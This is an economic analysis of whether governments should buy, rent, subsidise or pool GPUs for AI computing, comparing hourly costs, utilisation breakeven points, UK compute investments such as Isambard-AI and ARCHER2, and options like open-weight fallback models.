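H100s rented for $2.74 to $3.53 an hour in October 2026, according to EconoTimes. The table compares buying with renting at different chip prices and service lives. The last column gives the share of hours a government must use its own GPU for buying to cost the same as renting at $2.74 an hour.

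| Assumptions | Cost at 80% use | Cost at 40% use | Use needed to match $2.74 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000, four years | $2.05 | $4.10 | 60% |
| $40,000, three years | $2.53 | $5.06 | 74% |
| $40,000, six years | $1.58 | $3.15 | 46% |
| $30,000, four years | $1.70 | $3.39 | 49% |
| $60,000, four years | $2.77 | $5.53 | 81% |

Halving the use doubles the hourly cost, more than any other variation changes it. Isambard-AI cost £41,300 per chip, or about $52,000 at the time, including its data centre. On the same assumptions, each chip costs about $2.50 per hour at 80% use and would have to be busy 72% of the time to match the $2.74 rent.

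The formula leaves out interest and resale value, which partly offset each other. Borrowing at 4.5% adds about $0.10 an hour to a government's cost of owning a GPU. If the government sells the GPU after four years for a fifth of the original price, it recovers $0.23 an hour. Neoclouds borrow at about 9%, so a government's lower interest rate saves it only about $0.10 an hour compared with them.

For newer chips, whether buying is cheaper than renting depends mostly on which rental price is right. Guides quoted by IntuitionLabs put the price of a server with eight B200s at $400,000 to $500,000, or $50,000 to $62,500 per GPU, excluding the building and network. At $60,000 per GPU, a government would need to use a B200 60% of the time for owning it to cost the same as renting at $3.68 an hour, the price in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, which seems to date from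 April 2026. It would need to use the chip only 23% of the time if renting cost $9.52 an hour, the price reported for late November in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

The higher price is closer to what SpaceX, a large GPU owner, was asking. The company had just cut its Blackwell rates for smaller customers from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, according to Sen's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*, a third-hand account of SemiAnalysis' research. SpaceX was also looking for a new customer to rent about 50,000 H200s, after Anthropic reportedly decided not to renew its lease on them.

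Those cuts show that today's rents may not last for four years. The SemiAnalysis index of H100 rents fell from $6.62 an hour in late 2023 to $2.79 in July 2025. A government that bought H100s in 2023 to avoid the higher rent would have saved much less than it expected.

A government that rents GPUs still pays for idle time unless it can stop paying when it isn't using them. A ministry with a three-year cloud contract and few users has the same problem as one with an empty supercomputer. TechRadar's *The UK's AI strategy is missing one crucial piece* cites an analysis of about 23,000 cloud clusters in which GPUs were busy only 5% of the time on average. At that rate, a GPU rented for $2.74 an hour costs almost $55 per hour of useful work. The article's author works for io.net, which sells access to GPUs, and the 5% may partly reflect how intensively the chips were used as well as how often.

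### Reasons for a government to own GPUs

A government may have good reasons to own a machine even if renting is slightly cheaper. One is that secret or sensitive work requires control over who enters the building and what software runs there. However, this is a reason for dedicated hardware more than for ownership, since American intelligence agencies already do most of their classified AI work on networks that Amazon provides.

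Assured access is a stronger reason. SemiAnalysis lists short-term H100s as sold out from February to April 2026, so some customers could not get them even at a high price. TechRadar repeats a story from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz about a startup with a signed GPU contract. At the last minute, the provider told it to wait another three months because a bigger customer had offered three times as much.

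In November, Nvidia's Colette Kress told investors that some customers were renewing multi-year rentals of Hopper GPUs at up to twice the original price, according to IT之家. A university that owns its Hoppers avoids that increase, but when it needs more computing power than they provide, it has to wait like everyone else.

Supporters also point to research that companies neglect. A company has little reason to pay for a language model in Romansh or a study of a rare disease if most of the benefit goes to people who will never be its customers. Mark Parsons, who directs EPCC, the Edinburgh centre that runs the national supercomputer ARCHER2, called an evaluation of that machine a "resounding justification" of government investment. His centre benefits from such investment, but the basic economic argument is sound. It justifies public funding for the research, which could pay for rented GPUs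 just as well as for owned ones.

Running a large machine also trains engineers, and the AIRR evaluation found some evidence of this. But chips alone may not be enough to keep skilled people in the country. An evaluation of Britain's quantum research programme found that many of the researchers the programme trained would probably have gone abroad without its research hubs and doctoral centres (News Anyway, *UKRI evaluation finds £300 million quantum investment created 74 spinouts*, 2026). Those centres paid for people and training as well as equipment.

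Owning some capacity can also improve a government's bargaining position, because the government can turn down a bad rental offer and still keep its most important work running. The National Security Agency lacked that advantage in its talks with Anthropic.

### Four objections to public ownership

Chips go out of date quickly, and DSIT cited access to the latest hardware as a reason to rent. Posted cloud prices give this view some support. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) found that the median hourly price for the oldest group of GPUs fell from $1.77 in October 2024 to $1.06 in November 2026, while the median for the newest rose from $2.12 to $5.45.

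Nvidia's Jensen Huang replies that customers keep using old chips. In Sarı's middle group, which includes the A100 and H100, the median price rose from $1.35 to $1.60. Many academic projects run well on such chips. A government can also allow for early replacement in its calculations. In the main example, cutting the service life from four years to three adds $0.48 to the cost of each hour of use.

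Slow procurement is harder to defend. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) modelled the finances of data centres and found that starting quickly mattered more than energy prices or tax incentives. It estimates that a one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life. A research machine earns no rental income, but a year without electricity would still use up a quarter of its chips' life if they last four years.

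The best counterexamples are AIRR, which London Economics found was set up remarkably fast for a government project, and South Korea, which used existing data centres. Both suggest that a government should secure the building and power first and commit to a particular chip as late as it can.

Some critics expect publicly funded machines to stand idle, as most of the GPUs in India's scheme did. In Britain, by contrast, startups have asked for more computing time than Isambard-AI can provide, though that time is free.

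The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, worries more about building too late. Its *Sovereignty, Security, Scale* argues that Britain will miss its chance if it waits until demand is high. The UK government's *Compute evidence annex* warns of a possible shortfall of 5 gigawatts by 2030. Filling it would take up to 2.4 million GB200s, which would cost about $96 billion at $40,000 each. No plausible public purchase would cover that, so the private sector would have to do most of the early building.

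The last objection is that a government that buys Nvidia chips still depends on Nvidia and the US government. CNAS argues that a national data centre "only shifts exposure" from American cloud companies to American chip companies. *Navigating AI sovereignty* (2025), from the University of Cambridge's Bennett School, similarly argues that infrastructure spending should reduce strategic dependence as well as give people access to technology today.

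Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, shares this worry but draws a different conclusion. "We cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas," he said in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The best reply to CNAS is that some kinds of dependence are more dangerous than others. GPUs that a country already owns keep working even if it can't buy more. In 2026 the Trump administration barred non-Americans from Anthropic's latest models, according to Hindustan Times' *What Britain needs to do to grasp its big opportunities in AI*. Owned chips would have let a British hospital switch to an open-weight model. But this protection would last only a few years, because repairs and replacements still come from abroad.

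### The insurance argument

In *Unlocking AI-Led Productivity Growth in the United Kingdom*, Bellon, Deb and colleagues (2026) at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) tried to estimate the value of that protection. In their model, British companies adopt AI when it is cheaper than having people do a task. With normal access to foreign AI, output is 3.26% higher after five years.

They then modelled a 25% rise in the cost of adopting foreign AI, which a political dispute or a dominant supplier might cause. The gain fell to 0.54%, a loss of about £82 billion a year. Giving companies a British alternative 90% as good as the foreign one recovered about £40 billion of that loss. When the rise was 40%, the British alternative was worth £57 billion a year.

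The British government has committed just over £2 billion to AI investment, which is too little to create the IMF economists' alternative. Anthropic spent almost $9 billion on computing in six months, and the alternative needs skilled people, energy, training data and companies able to build with them, as well as subsidised computing. If £2 billion were enough, a 5% chance of a single year's disruption would justify spending it (5% of £40 billion is £2 billion).

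The 90% assumption is also generous for difficult work. Bellon and colleagues call it conservative but note that DeepSeek's score on one broad index was only about 74% of the leading model's.

The model's result is also very sensitive to price. A 25% increase wipes out more than four-fifths of the gain, but Kress said the price of AI output had fallen by almost 60% between May and November 2026. At that pace, falling prices would cancel a 25% rise in less than two months. The comparison is imperfect because adopting AI also requires staff and software, which aren't getting cheaper as fast. Even so, £82 billion is probably too high for a price rise alone, and a complete loss of access would be a better reason to buy insurance.

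The same model's estimates are a reason to spend elsewhere first. Clearer regulation would add 1.24 percentage points to output within five years, and more people with AI skills would add 0.83. Britain would get those gains whether or not anyone cut off its access to foreign AI models.

### The estimate of £6 for every £1

In November 2026 the British government published a report estimating that its AI computing investments return £6 for every £1 of public spending. The report accompanies the AIRR evaluation but covers more computing investments, according to Salmon. London Economics probably produced this report as well. DSIT had hired the firm for £214,422 to develop a framework for measuring such benefits (DSIT, 2025).

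Salmon gives the central estimate but not the calculation behind it. Economists usually calculate such ratios by estimating the value of the research, products and skills that a project produces, then subtracting the value that would have been produced anyway. They give less weight to later benefits, because money today is worth more than money in ten years, and divide the total by the public cost.

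An earlier London Economics study, *The scientific and economic impacts of ARCHER2, the UK's national supercomputer* (2026), attributes most of that machine's benefits to academic research. It estimates a return of £8.30 for every £1 spent. The costs were about £100 million for the computer and £400 million for the research done on it. The benefits came to £4.2 billion over five years. Academic research accounted for £3.7 billion of that, for example when companies used the findings or did more research of their own. Spinouts, new products and trained staff accounted for the other £517 million.

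Without the academic research, ARCHER2 would have returned about £1.03 for every £1. Nearly the whole case therefore depends on how much economic value a pound of research funding creates. Economists usually estimate this using averages from earlier studies, because nobody can trace every scientific result to the products it eventually makes possible. The £8.30 also covers the machine and the research grants together, so it doesn't isolate what the machine added.

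If the £6 figure depends on similar assumptions, several common problems would lower it. The table shows their effect on a hypothetical project with a ratio of exactly £6.

| Change | Benefit for every £1 |
|---|---|
| No change | £6.00 |
| Costs rise by 25% | £4.80 |
| The machine opens a year late and still retires on schedule after four years | £4.50 |
| A further 40% of the benefits would have happened anyway | £3.60 |
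| All three | £2.16 |

The project still pays for itself despite all three problems. It would lose money only if the benefits were less than a sixth of the estimate, so the conclusion that some public computing is worthwhile is more reliable than the estimate of £6 of benefit per £1 spent.

Expansion could also lower the return. If reviewers choose well, the best projects get time on the first machine, and the twentieth runs weaker ones. And if free GPUs help a British startup take customers from another British company, the startup's extra revenue is not a gain for the country.

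Some other British programmes have higher reported returns, and others lower. The quantum evaluation found £1.24 of benefits for every £1 of costs (£547 million against £442 million), though some of the benefits were forecasts for 2030 and 2031. DSIT puts the net benefit of Knowledge Transfer Partnerships, which place graduates in companies, at £4.20 to £5.50 per pound. Evaluators use different methods and time periods, so these figures are not a reliable way to rank the programmes.

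The government can't use the return of £6 per £1 spent to decide whether to buy or rent GPUs, because a cancer researcher gets the same result from an hour on a rented H100 as on an owned one. If computing were the only cost and the government could rent the same hours for 20% less, the return would rise to £7.50. If renting cost more, the return would fall.

### Rental subsidies and cloud contracts

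TechRadar's article describes a British startup that needs 500 GPUs for eight weeks, or 672,000 GPU-hours. Renting them at $2.74 an hour would cost $1.8 million. A 40% subsidy, the rate India uses, would cost the government about $740,000, while buying 500 GPUs at $40,000 each would cost $20 million. The subsidy is the better choice unless other users are waiting for the GPUs when the eight weeks end.

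In a shortage, a subsidy gives one group more money to bid for the same chips. Some of the public money then goes to cloud companies as higher rents, and users without a subsidy may lose access. Providers may also be unwilling to rent to a small startup for just eight weeks. TechRadar reports that CoreWeave raised its minimum contract from one year to three.

A government can solve that problem by signing the long contract itself and giving out the time in smaller pieces. It then takes on the risk of idle chips, so it should reserve only what it is fairly sure people will use. Suppose researchers always need 1,000 GPUs and need another 1,000 for three months of the year. With the owned GPUs from the main example and rent at $2.74, the yearly costs would be:

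| Arrangement | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Rent everything by the hour | $30.0 million |
| Own 2,000 GPUs | $28.8 million |
| Own 1,000 and rent 1,000 for three months | $20.4 million |

The mixed arrangement costs almost a third less than either of the others. It works only if the extra GPUs are available when researchers need them, and a shortage makes that less likely. A cloud contract that guarantees some extra capacity would help, though the provider would charge for keeping it ready.

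### Buying with other countries

Several countries can share a machine that none of them could afford or keep busy alone, which lets each run much larger jobs without buying more chips. If ten governments each bought 10,000 GPUs, each would need about 290 days to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% of peak speed. If they put all 100,000 in one cluster, each could use the whole cluster for 36 days a year and finish the same run in 29 days.

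Europe's EuroHPC programme already works on this principle. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) treats pooled computing as a commons, like a shared fishery, where what one user takes leaves less for the others. Drawing on economist Elinor Ostrom's studies of how communities manage such resources, it argues that a commons becomes unstable if members can take from it without contributing. EuroHPC addresses this by basing each side's computing time on what it paid. Members still have to agree on where to build and whose work comes first in an emergency, and few would put their most secret work on a machine in another country.

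Belfield proposes a much more ambitious partnership, in which the United States, its allies and private companies would train frontier models together. It would begin with a pilot project, expand if that went well, then absorb the remaining frontier projects and finally seek agreements with rival countries. Access to scarce chips would be the main reason to join.

Belfield argues that an international project could be safer and more legitimate than one run by a technology company or a single country. Training would take place at a few sites with strict security, and more than one government would have a say in how the resulting model was used. The plan also has an advantage over national purchases because it could pool enough computing power for experiments as well as the final training run.

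However, the allies would still depend on the United States, which would lead the project and already controls chip exports. The leading companies would have to give up projects on which they have staked hundreds of billions of dollars. Belfield expects institutions of this kind to take years or decades to build. Frontier models from smaller training runs, such as Anthropic's, also weaken the case for the partnership. A shared research machine is a more realistic first step and would be useful even if the larger partnership never happened.

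### Purchase guarantees for new chips

Britain's £150 million commitment to new inference chips leaves the technical risk with the chip company. With a research grant, the government would bear that risk because it would pay even if the chip failed.

A purchase guarantee is a poor way to get computing power soon, because designing and manufacturing a chip takes years and the result may not run existing software well. The guarantee also has to be large enough to change an investor's decision. Several governments could offer a larger one together by agreeing on one specification. Each would have less freedom to favour its own companies, but a chip company with one large guaranteed order would find it easier to raise money and book factory space.

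A successful new company would probably still rely on Nvidia's suppliers, so a guarantee can give buyers more chip designers to choose from without making chips much less scarce.

### Paying for access to finished models

Many public bodies don't need to buy or rent GPUs. A council that wants to summarise letters can pay an AI developer for each request, and the developer handles the hardware. The council gets the newest model and pays nothing when nobody is using it.

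An essential service could lose access to an AI model it has come to rely on. ITPro's *A big tech taskforce has unveiled a blueprint for UK AI leadership* reports that an industry taskforce, which includes executives from Microsoft, Nscale, Cisco and BT, wants the British government to require a fallback for such services, starting with healthcare. Some of those companies would profit from supplying the fallback, but it need not be expensive. One server with eight B200s costs $400,000 to $500,000 and could hold an open-weight model as large as South Korea's A.X K1. A national health service would need many such servers, and staff would have to test the replacement on real work before an emergency.

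According to CNAS, most countries see sovereignty over AI models as the ability to run and change a model at home, without relying on a foreign company's online service. An open-weight model provides much of that ability. Of the 25 national projects that adapted an existing model and said which one, 14 used Meta's Llama.

### Choosing a purchase for each purpose

| Purpose | Usual first choice | When to choose something else |
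|---|---|---|
| Everyday public services | Pay for access to models | Keep a tested open-weight fallback for essential services |
| Secret government work | Dedicated hardware, owned or leased | Use commercial services for work that is not secret |
| University research | A shared public machine for steady demand | Rent for busy periods and for newer chips |
| Short startup projects | Rental subsidy | Reserve capacity in advance if providers refuse short contracts |
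| A national-language model | Adapt an open-weight model | Train from scratch if full control of the training data matters |
| A new chip supplier | Purchase guarantee | Give research grants if the design is still far from a product |
| A frontier model | A pooled project or a very large long-term contract | Buy access if the aim is only to use such a model |

Frontier training is the hardest use of GPUs for a single medium-sized country to justify. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs at $40,000 each costs $4 billion, before any spending on experiments, researchers or the next model. Bellon and colleagues support more domestic AI capacity in Britain but advise against trying to replicate frontier AI. By June 2026, CNAS had counted 21 national projects to train smaller models from scratch, more than twice as many as at the end of 2024.
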